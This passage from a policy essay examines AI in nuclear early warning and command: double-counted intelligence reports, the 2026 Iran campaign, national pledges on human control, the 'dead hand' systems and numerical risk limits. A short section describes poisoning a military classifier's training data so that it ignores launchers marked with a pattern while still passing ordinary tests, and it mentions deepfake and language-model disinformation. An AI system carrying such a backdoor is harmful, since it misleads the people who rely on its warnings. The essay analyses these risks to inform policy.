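odds after the reports = odds before × 5 for each independent report

The odds start at 1 to 9 (10%). One report raises them to 5 to 9 (36%), and a second raises them to 25 to 9 (74%) if it is counted as new evidence. In this example the second report only retells the first, so the right answer is still 36%. Counting another retelling as new evidence would take the adviser to 93%.

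At 36%, an adviser might ask for another satellite pass or suggest calling the other government. At 74%, the same adviser might recommend putting nuclear forces on higher alert, which the other side's satellites could detect. The adviser has reasoned correctly from two sources that appear separate. The mistake happened earlier, when people passed on the conclusion without saying where it came from.

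Faster reporting leaves less time to notice the duplication. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an AI agent that reduced one reporting process for a White House task force on the football World Cup from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Most of the time saved was presumably spent typing, but someone who spends 20 minutes on a report also has a chance to ask where its contents came from.

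Some AI assessments cannot be traced to a single source. Garrett Lee, an executive at the technology company Broadcom, told the same conference about a hypothetical system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans. If asked which units would soon have readiness problems, the system could combine the data into an assessment that none of the source documents contained. Lee was worried about secrecy, but the same ability would also cause trouble for the adviser, because a conclusion that drew on the flagged image and a dozen other records might look like new evidence.

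### Manipulation by an adversary

The errors so far have been accidents, but an adversary could also cause them. Shanahan uses a US National Academies definition of AI "corruption", which covers deliberate or unintentional manipulation of a system's data, hardware or software that makes its results missing, inaccurate or misleading.

Poisoning is manipulation that takes place before anyone uses the system. An attacker slips altered examples into the training data so that the model learns a specific mistake, such as ignoring any launcher with a certain pattern painted on its roof. The model would pass ordinary tests, because the testers wouldn't know to include the pattern.

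Decoys can mislead a model without altering it. Airwars reports that decoys, snow and dense foliage all hinder Project Maven, and that its accuracy can fall below 30% in deserts where the weather changes the landscape quickly. In the worked example, suppose decoys made the classifier flag 30% of harmless cases while its users believed it flagged 10%. One flag would then justify a belief of only 16%. An adviser who didn't know about the decoys would still arrive at 36%, or at 74% after counting the image twice.

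Adversaries can use faked media without access to military software. Shanahan expects them to use deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video) to invent statements by political or military leaders during a crisis. They could also use language models to write disinformation that targets public opinion, the signs that warning staff watch for, or even a military's internal messages. A program that summarises foreign broadcasts might then put an invented speech in the same paragraph as real ones.

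It is less obvious who would want to do this. A nuclear power has little to gain from making a rival expect an attack, since the rival might strike first. It has a better reason to hide its preparations, which it could do by poisoning the rival's classifier so that it misses launchers. A third party hoping to draw two powers into a war would have a motive to fake an attack, but it probably wouldn't have the access needed to poison a military model and would be more likely to use a fake video. Shanahan thinks adversaries are likely to exploit these weaknesses, but he doesn't describe a case in which they have.

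### The 2026 war against Iran

No public evidence shows that AI has changed a decision to use nuclear weapons, but an influence that nobody noticed would leave no public record. Critics therefore look to conventional war for evidence, especially the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

The main tool was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and suggested weapons. With Anthropic's Claude added, commanders could generate lists of targets and rank them by importance. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

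A human remained in the loop throughout, at least formally. DefenseScoop quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, as saying humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He also said AI could shorten processes from hours or days to seconds.

Accounts differ on Claude's role in choosing targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest". According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The difference may be partly one of wording, since a point of interest could become a target when an officer approves it. Even so, the public can't tell from these accounts how much of the choosing the software did.

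On that first day, an American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi uses the strike to show what could happen in nuclear warning if people act on AI-generated assessments without checking the underlying intelligence.

According to several accounts, the Americans' information about the site was badly out of date. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* summarises a United Nations inquiry, which found that the school had murals, signs and a playground, and had operated since 2016 behind a wall separating it from a Revolutionary Guard naval complex. The inquiry blamed the US military for failing to update its targeting databases and to confirm that the building was a military objective. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) describes the finding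 as a reckless failure to verify the target. An American analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but The Decoder reports that the note went unseen because the relevant systems weren't connected.

AI's part in the strike is much less certain. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the complex had probably been on a target list that people had built over decades, and that the military was using AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Officials also told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Klare calls AI's role unclear but describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the site had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

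Later reporting gave AI a larger role. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, an October Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, says that Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated images and an over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike. The Pentagon had not released the investigators' report, and an official said the inquiry was continuing.

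The US military used AI widely in the campaign, and old data and poor checking contributed to the strike. But nobody has publicly established that AI put the school on the list, that AI raised its priority, or that an officer approved the strike because of an AI recommendation. "Over-reliance" could mean any of these, or it could mean that reviewers assumed the software would have caught an outdated entry, which would fit Albergotti's account of a human error.

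Even the military may be unable to answer such questions, as an earlier death suggests. In February 2024 American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that machine learning had helped find them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When reporters asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes. Airwars takes this to mean that the military can't tell whether any particular strike used AI. The statement was narrower, but it does mean that the command could not match a death it had investigated to its own list of strikes.

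The comparison holds better for nuclear planning than for the response to an incoming nuclear attack. An officer reviewing hundreds of targets a day can't give each one much attention, but a report of an incoming attack would get the attention of everyone in the chain of command, who would also have readings from separate sensors. Staff prepare nuclear strike options in peacetime, however, and those options depend on databases that can go out of date just as the entry for Minab did.

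### Staff work and older software

Supporters of AI can answer that leaders have never seen the raw facts. Aides have always chosen which reports to pass on, trimmed the caveats and sometimes mistaken one source for two, an error intelligence officers call circular reporting. None of the false alarms of 1960, 1979 and 1983 involved machine learning. Shanahan accepts that some of the effects he describes might not differ much from those of the pre-AI era. He also thinks that dismissing a machine's output in favour of gut instinct could be equally calamitous in a nuclear crisis.

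This reply is right that hidden filtering isn't new, so critics have to show that AI makes it worse. Their best argument is probably that AI can lead many offices to miss the same things, much as two sensors are more likely to share errors when one program interprets both.

The effect can be large. Suppose the adviser's second report comes from a new photograph instead, but the same classifier has labelled it. After one flag, the classifier flags the next picture of the base 80% of the time if an attack is being prepared and 60% of the time if not. The second rate is so high because it mislabels the same vehicles again. Of the 50 real cases, 40 get a second flag, and so do 54 of the 90 harmless ones. Two flags therefore justify only a 43% belief that an attack is being prepared, compared with 74% if the reports came from two independent sources.

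AI also leaves fewer people to notice errors. Airwars cites Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the geospatial agency, as claiming that a 20-person team using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If so, a hundredth as many people might remember that a building had become a school. Albergotti reports that the immediate worry is whether reviewers can keep up, or will approve decisions without enough time to examine them.

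Questioning the source becomes harder too. An adviser can telephone the analyst who wrote "probable" and ask why. If the analyst took the word from a language model, they may only be able to ask the model again, and its explanation may not match how it produced the word. Engineers installed older warning software as part of a known system, but any staff member with access can use a language model to write a paragraph, and a list of the AI systems in NC3 would miss that use.

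AI could also catch some of these mistakes. Albergotti notes that software that compares satellite images might have spotted the new walls and separate entrance at Minab, though it is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison. A similar tool could have shown the adviser that both reports came from one image, but only if the image's reference number had stayed with them at every handover.

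## The case for fixed limits on what AI may do

One answer to AI influence that people may not notice is to bar AI from certain roles, however well it performs in tests. In *AI Guardrails Act*, her office's summary of a US Senate bill, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan argues that militaries must decide which decisions stay with humans "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". She also urges the Pentagon to adopt military AI quickly and widely.

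Nuclear-armed states have made several promises of this kind. Most cover the final order to use nuclear weapons, but few cover the warnings and advice that come before it.

### Reasons that don't depend on test results

Slotkin argues that some command decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide", and for nuclear launch she cites the potential for mass destruction. She mentions accountability only when discussing autonomous lethal weapons, but it is also a reason to keep machines away from the order to launch nuclear weapons. Voters, courts and legislatures can hold a president responsible for an order, but punishing a program would serve no purpose. This argument would apply even if a machine made fewer mistakes than a president.

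Another argument is that nobody can measure how reliably an AI system would perform in a real nuclear crisis. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singaporean research school, that there is little data for training or testing AI in nuclear command, so a system that does well in simulations may struggle in real operations. Even if a system passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million, at the same confidence level, would take about 3 million flawless trials, all of them resembling a real nuclear crisis.

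Limits set in peacetime may also be easier to keep than judgements made under pressure, when a commander who fears falling behind a rival can find a reason for another exception. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations in wartime unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI as experts warn of wider risks*).

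These arguments don't all apply to the same roles. Accountability is a good reason to keep AI away from the launch order, but it matters less for sorting radar echoes, which nobody thinks of as a moral decision. The lack of realistic tests is a problem for warning software too, but banning AI there would mean giving up any classifier that removes most false missile tracks and might therefore prevent a false alarm. Fixed limits are therefore easier to defend for the launch order, where few governments want AI anyway, than for warning and advice, where its use is growing.

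### What the nuclear powers have promised

France, Britain and the United States made the broadest promise in a 2022 joint statement for a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They committed to keeping people involved in, and in control of, every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to early warning, intelligence and advice, but "critical" narrows it, since each government can decide for itself which actions are critical.

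The statement, though the broadest of the promises, also requires a person to take part without barring AI from any role before the decision. A trained model could combine every sensor reading, and the three governments would arguably be keeping their word as long as an analyst approved the result.

The promise that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in Lima on 16 November 2024 is much narrower. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) quotes the White House's account that both presidents agreed to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An official Chinese summary made the same point. The presidents also agreed to develop military AI prudently, but set no limit on its use in warning or advice. The agreement still mattered diplomatically because China had never made such a statement before, as KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first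 step to limit AI and nuclear decisions* (2024) notes.

The US Congress chose different words a month later, in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025. Under the U.S. Congress' *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, it is American policy that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section names three things to protect:

- the functioning of the weapons
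- the validation of messages from command authorities
- the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President"

All three concern the weapons or what happens after a president has decided. Early warning appears elsewhere in the section, as an area where AI presents "opportunities" to strengthen security. Congress added that the armed forces should take particular care not to make critical strategic assets easier to compromise, but it did not require a human to check a warning. The section is law, but its wording, "should not compromise," gives a court or an inspector little to enforce.

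In 2025 STRATCOM promised human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, as in the 2022 statement. In 2026 it replaced "informing" with "advising". A radar track can inform a president, but it would be odd to say that it advises one. Read strictly, the new wording covers the officer who presents the options but may not cover the software that assembled the warning. The change could also be a drafter's choice that reflects no change in policy, and one word is weak evidence either way.

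Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The main American evidence of what they agreed is what Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC after returning home. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Bessent added that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

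This covers far more military activity than the 2024 agreement. Bessent's quoted remarks don't mention nuclear weapons, but a nuclear strike is obviously a major military operation, so it should be included by implication. The condition is weaker, because a human can be "involved" in a decision that a machine makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's state news agency as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to ensure that "AI remains under human control". VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, so there is no agreed text to compare with the one from Lima.

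### Russia, the other nuclear states and the United Nations

Of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT, only Russia took part in neither the 2022 statement nor the 2024 agreement. It showed its public position most clearly in a vote at the United Nations.

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence into command, control and communications systems* (resolution 80/23). Member states demanded human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command system, including any part that contains AI. They urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". They also asked those states to voluntarily tell international forums how they would carry out these policies.

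The resolution isn't legally binding. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 118 states voted for it, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Pakistan, India and China abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

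Mennesson and Harjani collected states' objections to the Assembly resolution. Russia thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan complained that the resolution missed risks outside NC3 and overlooked how much nuclear states differ in how they manage their systems and what they disclose about them.

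In these votes, France and Britain were probably objecting more to outsiders setting the rule and asking for published doctrine than to human control itself. They had already promised human control over "informing and executing", which is nearly as broad as what the Assembly demanded, so the votes should not be read as support for machines that launch missiles. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear states were concerned that even a non-binding resolution would create expectations about their conduct.

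American opposition seems to go further. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States also voted against a more general resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one in 2024. The U.S. delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology. Only five states opposed that resolution in the final vote, and neither France nor Britain was among them.

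India explained its position more fully in October 2026. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges @UN Disarmament Debate* (2026) quotes India's delegate, Manish Tewari, as saying "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". He accepted that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", but his principle, like the one Biden and Xi affirmed, covers only the decision itself.

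At a conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026) reports that they named early warning systems among the places where AI could raise the risk. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

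### Bills in the US Congress

Members of Congress have tried to write a firmer limit into American law. In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, but Congress did not pass it. Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also ban the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance, and would ban autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. Her bill appears to have made no progress as a standalone measure.

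The idea has got further as part of the annual defence bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June 2026 would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out a ban that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier on using AI to target nuclear weapons. Her ban would have covered a role well before the launch order, in planning work where an outdated database or a mislabelled image could do harm.

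The committee's limit was not yet law in early December. The Senate failed to open debate on its bill on 14 July, when a vote of 50 to 46 fell short of the 60 needed. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its own version by 219 to 206 on 22 July. Liang describes the House committee's text on autonomous weapons and AI as less specific and more deferential to the Pentagon. Huber (2026) wrote in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* that Congress was still negotiating a final version on 28 November. Lawmakers were still disputing parts of it a week later.

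Putting the limit into law matters more than it did a few years ago. Liang reports that in January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused contract changes that removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took coercive action against the company. In June, Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons. If suppliers have to allow any lawful use and officials can rewrite policy, limits set by statute are the most durable.

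### Which promises cover warning and advice

The table compares the main texts. "Covered" means that the wording requires human control or involvement, or would forbid AI from making the decision.

| Text | Key words | Final decision or order | Warning and advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France, UK and US, 2022 | "informing and executing" | Covered | Covered if "critical" |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Covered | Not covered |
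| Section 1638, 2024 | "positive human actions in execution" | Carrying out and validating the order | Not covered |
| STRATCOM, 2025 | "informing and executing" | Covered | Covered if "critical" |
| STRATCOM, 2026 | "advising and executing" | Covered | Advice covered, warning unclear |
| UN resolution, 2025 | "command, control and communications systems" | Covered | Covered, but not binding |
| India, 2026 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Covered | Not covered |
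| Trump and Xi, 2026, as reported | "major military operation" | Covered by implication | Unclear |
| AI Guardrails Act (bill) | "launch or detonation" | Would be covered | Not covered |
| Senate defence bill, FY2027 (draft) | "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" | Would be covered | Not covered |

The texts that cover warning and advice all require human control there. Only the two bills would exclude AI from anything, and they apply only to the launch. None of these texts would stop a language model from drafting part of an intelligence summary, or require anyone to tell the president if one did.

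### Whether anyone can check

Critics of these promises say that no government can verify that another is keeping them. Arms control has usually relied on counting things, such as missile silos in satellite photographs or the warheads on a missile during an inspection. Software has nothing comparable to count. A state that let foreign inspectors examine its command system would show them how to attack it, and it could install different code after they left. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen agreement.

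Countries have made promises of this sort before. In 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming American and Russian strategic missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could check that the other had complied, and crews could have restored the targets within minutes. The agreement improved relations a little and did no harm, but it gave neither side much protection. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a more worrying precedent. It had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme after joining.

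How much verification matters depends on what a state would gain by cheating. The Soviet Union expected a military advantage from its biological weapons. A government that secretly let AI launch its missiles would risk an accidental war that also threatened its own population, so it has a selfish reason to keep its promise. This makes an unverified pledge about the launch order more believable than most others.

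The same reasoning works against a pledge on warning and advice. Generals expect AI to give them an advantage there, so a state that keeps its promise may worry that its rival is gaining one by cheating. Outsiders would also find such cheating harder to detect, since it might only be an analyst using a chatbot. States would therefore have little incentive to comply with an international ban on AI in these roles, and inspection would be weak.

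A country can still check its own forces without a rival's cooperation. Legislators and inspectors with security clearances can ask which programs handle warning data. The Senate committee's draft would require AI and autonomous weapon systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, and would create a central store of reports on failures and near misses. But the office that would test these systems faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, so there might be few inspectors in practice. Domestic checks also don't reassure a rival, who has to take the results on trust.

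### What counts as the loop

The other common objection is that "human in the loop" can describe almost any arrangement. Suppose software combines satellite and radar data and reports an incoming attack. A government could claim to have a human in the loop in any of these cases:

- The president approves the launch after hearing a summary of the software's report.
- An analyst approves the report before it goes up the chain, but sees only the combined data.
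- An analyst sees the separate sensor readings, has several minutes to compare them, and can stop the report.

Only the last arrangement would have made it easy to repeat the check that exposed the false alarm of 1979. Mennesson and Harjani accept that governments still have to define human control and decide what counts as oversight. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has the same weakness, since it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that Liang notes has lacked a clear definition.

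Drafters can reduce this problem by stating specific requirements. The Senate committee's draft says that human judgement, in the systems it covers, requires people to be able to supervise the system, intervene or shut it down, take manual control, and receive enough data to monitor it. A similar rule for nuclear warning might require at least one of the two sensor reports behind an alert to reach officers without passing through a trained model. An inspector could check that, whereas people could disagree about what "human control" means.

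Such a rule would need a definition of AI, since missile warning has used programmed rules for decades and a ban on all automation would shut it down. AI could also still influence decisions indirectly, through intelligence offices and shared databases. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states must turn a broad political principle into "operational safeguards". Because "the loop" is vague, existing promises restrict much less than they seem to. That is a good reason to develop such safeguards, but it doesn't show that fixed limits are a bad idea.

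### The argument for an American "dead hand"

A few strategists want less human involvement at the last stage. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that hypersonic and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between detection and impact, and that a president might soon have too little time to understand an attack, choose a response and send the order. They proposed considering an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct American forces according to responses chosen in advance.

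They could reply to Slotkin that a human would still have decided, because the president would have made the choice earlier, in calmer conditions, much as planners write strike options in peacetime. None of the promises in the table specifies when a human must decide, so a determined lawyer might argue that a standing order satisfies some of them. But a standing order would defeat the purpose of those promises, because nobody could use what they knew on the day to doubt the warning, as Petrov did in 1983.

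The proposal also makes the launch depend on the warning of an attack, which is the least certain part of the process, so a false alert would start a nuclear war. The United States has a less dangerous way to guarantee retaliation. Its missile submarines at sea are very hard to find and would probably survive a first strike, so a president doesn't have to respond before the warheads land. Warning times may get shorter, as Lowther and McGiffin argue, but a country can respond by making its forces and communications harder to destroy. That reduces the pressure to launch quickly without handing the decision to software.

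### The Soviet Perimeter system

The phrase "dead hand" comes from Perimeter, a system that the Soviet Union put into service in 1985 to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Much of what outsiders know comes from former Soviet officers, and accounts differ on how automatic it was. In the best-known version, it worked like this:

1. The leadership switched the system on during a crisis.
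2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation.
3. The system checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff.
4. If there had been explosions and the General Staff was silent, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker.
5. The crew could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

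Soviet planners reportedly considered a version of Perimeter without the crew and rejected it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said the system still existed and was on duty.

Perimeter didn't need machine learning. It waited for nuclear explosions, whereas the system Lowther and McGiffin proposed for the United States would respond to the detection of an attack. The reflected sunlight that caused the 1983 false alarm could not have triggered Perimeter, because it produced no shock waves or radiation on the ground. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, argued that Perimeter made war less likely, because a leader who was sure of retaliation could wait when a doubtful warning arrived. This is a serious argument for some automation, but it depends on the sensors working and on someone switching the system off when the crisis ends.

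Perimeter also shows why a promise of human control may not be enough. The crew in the bunker would have been in the loop by almost any formal definition, but they would have known little beyond the system's output, and everyone who could have corrected them would have been dead or unreachable.

### How British politicians and the public react to automated threats

A state might also automate its nuclear forces to frighten an opponent. Threats to use nuclear weapons are hard to believe when carrying them out would be suicidal, because the opponent expects the leader to back down. A leader who has handed the launch to a machine can no longer back down, which may make the threat more credible.

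Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea in *Out of the Loop* (2025). They ran survey experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance, on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a crisis in which Russia invades Estonia and makes a nuclear threat. The researchers varied whether an automated launch system backed the threat, then compared how credible participants found the threat and how willing they were to back down. The results supported their theory that automation could make the threat more credible and increase willingness to back down.

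Surveying real legislators is a strength, since most survey experiments on nuclear crises survey only the public. But answering a questionnaire is very different from facing a real ultimatum, so the size of an effect in a survey is a poor guide to its size in a crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz present the result as a danger. The automated threat works by increasing the chance of a nuclear war that nobody chooses, and a government determined to conquer might accept that risk.

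This weakens the argument that states will keep their promises about the launch order out of self-interest. A government that wants to coerce its neighbours may see a benefit in breaking the promise openly. But it would then have to convince its opponent that no officer could stop the launch, and an opponent who can't inspect the system has good reason to suspect a bluff.

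## The case for a numerical limit on the risk of accidental launch

A government can keep a human in the loop and still run a high risk of launching nuclear weapons by mistake. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) argue that nuclear-armed states should limit the risk itself, for example by capping the chance of an accidental launch at 1 in 10 million a year. The cap would apply to a command system whatever mix of people, AI and older software it contained.

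They use "accidental" broadly. Their main example is a launch that leaders order because they believe a false warning. Other writers call this inadvertent war and keep "accidental" for a launch that no leader ordered.

### A limit on the outcome

Saltini and Pan borrow the idea from the regulation of nuclear power. A prescriptive rule requires an engineer to install particular safeguards, while a performance-based rule sets the result and lets the engineer choose how to achieve it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the example of a performance-based rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a rip-cord or an automatic device opens it. Requiring a human in the loop is prescriptive, like requiring a rip-cord without checking how often people pull it in time.

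Their proposal has four steps:

1. States agree on a safety goal in words, such as that AI in nuclear command should not increase the risk of nuclear use.
2. They turn the goal into a risk threshold, a stated level of risk above which a state may not use a system.
3. Each state estimates the risk of its own configuration of AI and other systems.
4. If the estimate is over the threshold, the state removes the riskiest uses of AI or strengthens its safeguards.

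The third step uses probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely an accident is by mapping the chains of failures that lead to it and assigning each failure a probability. Saltini and Pan think it suits AI because engineers often can't trace why a model fails but can still estimate how often it does. A numerical limit would also apply equally to states that use AI in very different ways, and wouldn't need rewriting whenever a new kind of model appeared.

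They want the United States and China to agree on limits first, then bring in the other permanent members of the UN Security Council and the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They argue that rules about software are too hard to verify and that broad safety goals are more practical. But a numerical limit is also hard to verify. China would have to trust an American estimate built from secret false-alarm rates and secret procedures, and an official could lower the estimate by changing a single input.

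### The reactor precedent

American regulators began to estimate the risk of reactor accidents with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Before that, engineers assumed severe conditions for a set of hypothetical accidents and added layers of protection, without working out how likely each accident was. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 increased the pressure to state explicitly how safe is safe enough.

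The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986. One goal was that an average person living within a mile of a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The Commission also suggested that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan present this figure as a benchmark that regulators later refined.

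The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes a less successful history. The Commission had only proposed the one-in-a-million figure for its staff to examine, and the staff spent years trying to define a "large release". In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the guideline far stricter than the health goals it was supposed to serve, and the Commission let them stop. The staff instead used a limit of less than 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to the reactor core and no more than 1 in 10 for a failure of the containment building once the core is damaged. Multiplied together, these give 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times looser than the original guideline.

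The Commission also decided in 1990 that the estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. It used the goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole were strict enough, while each plant still had to comply with the regulations. Saltini and Pan want something stronger than the reactor precedent, a threshold that a particular configuration passes or fails.

American reactor regulation has since moved further in their direction. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, an optional licensing framework called Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, says the framework lets applicants set high-level safety objectives and show how their reactors meet them.

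The two replacement figures may be the more useful precedent for nuclear command. Damage to a reactor core is rare, but it has happened several times in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, so regulators can compare their estimates with experience. False data reach threat assessment conferences often enough to count, so a nuclear-armed state could likewise set a limit on how often this happens and a separate limit on the chance that the later safeguards fail.

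### A worked event tree

An event tree starts with one thing going wrong and follows what could happen next, branching at each safeguard according to whether it works or fails. Saltini and Pan describe a tree that begins when an AI system generates false threat data. Another system may correct the data automatically, or operators may catch the error by checking the original sensor readings. If both safeguards fail, staff prepare strike recommendations based on the false data.

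Saltini and Pan give no probabilities for these branches, so the figures in the following example are invented. Suppose false threat data arise once in ten years. The automatic cross-check misses them 1 time in 100, operators miss what gets through 1 time in 100, and leaders act on what remains 1 time in 1,000. The risk is then:

1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100 million a year

This is a tenth of the proposed limit, but the limit covers every way an accidental launch could begin, including a cyberattack, a faulty satellite or a training tape in the wrong machine. An analyst has to draw a tree for each and add up the results. Ten starting events as risky as this one would together reach the limit.

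Now suppose that operators rely on the AI picture containing the false data instead of looking at the original readings, and miss the error half the time. The risk rises to 5 in 10 million, which is over the limit. If the AI also writes the summary for leaders, and they act on its confident account 1 time in 20, the risk is 250 times the limit.

| | Operators check original data | Operators rely on the AI picture | Leaders are misled too |
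| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False threat data arise, per year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Automatic cross-check misses them | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Operators miss them | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Leaders act on them | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Risk of launch, per year | 1 in 100 million | 5 in 10 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| Compared with the limit | One-tenth | 5 times | 250 times |

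All three arrangements have a human in the loop, and false data arise equally often in each, but the risk differs 2,500-fold because people can see different information in each. To get the last arrangement back under the limit by improving the automatic check alone, engineers would have to cut its misses from 1 in 100 to 1 in 25,000. Giving operators and leaders a separate source of information would probably be easier.

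### Safeguards that fail together

The last two columns are examples of common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because they depend on the same faulty thing. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is still correct, provided that each one takes account of what has already gone wrong. It would be a mistake to measure how often operators miss errors in ordinary conditions, get 1 in 100, and use that figure in a tree where the operators' screens are already wrong.

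A common cause can matter even if it is rare. Suppose the safeguards work as in the first column in 19 out of 20 incidents, and in the other one both operators and leaders depend on the faulty AI picture, as in the last column. The total risk is still about 13 times the limit, and more than 99% of it comes from that one incident in 20. An inspector who looked at a few typical incidents would probably see safeguards working independently.

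Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes how a B-52 bomber carrying two nuclear bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms, and the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of them. A single low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion. Anyone who had multiplied the four mechanisms' small failure rates together would have badly underestimated the danger, because one crash could defeat most of them.

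### Numerical standards for warheads

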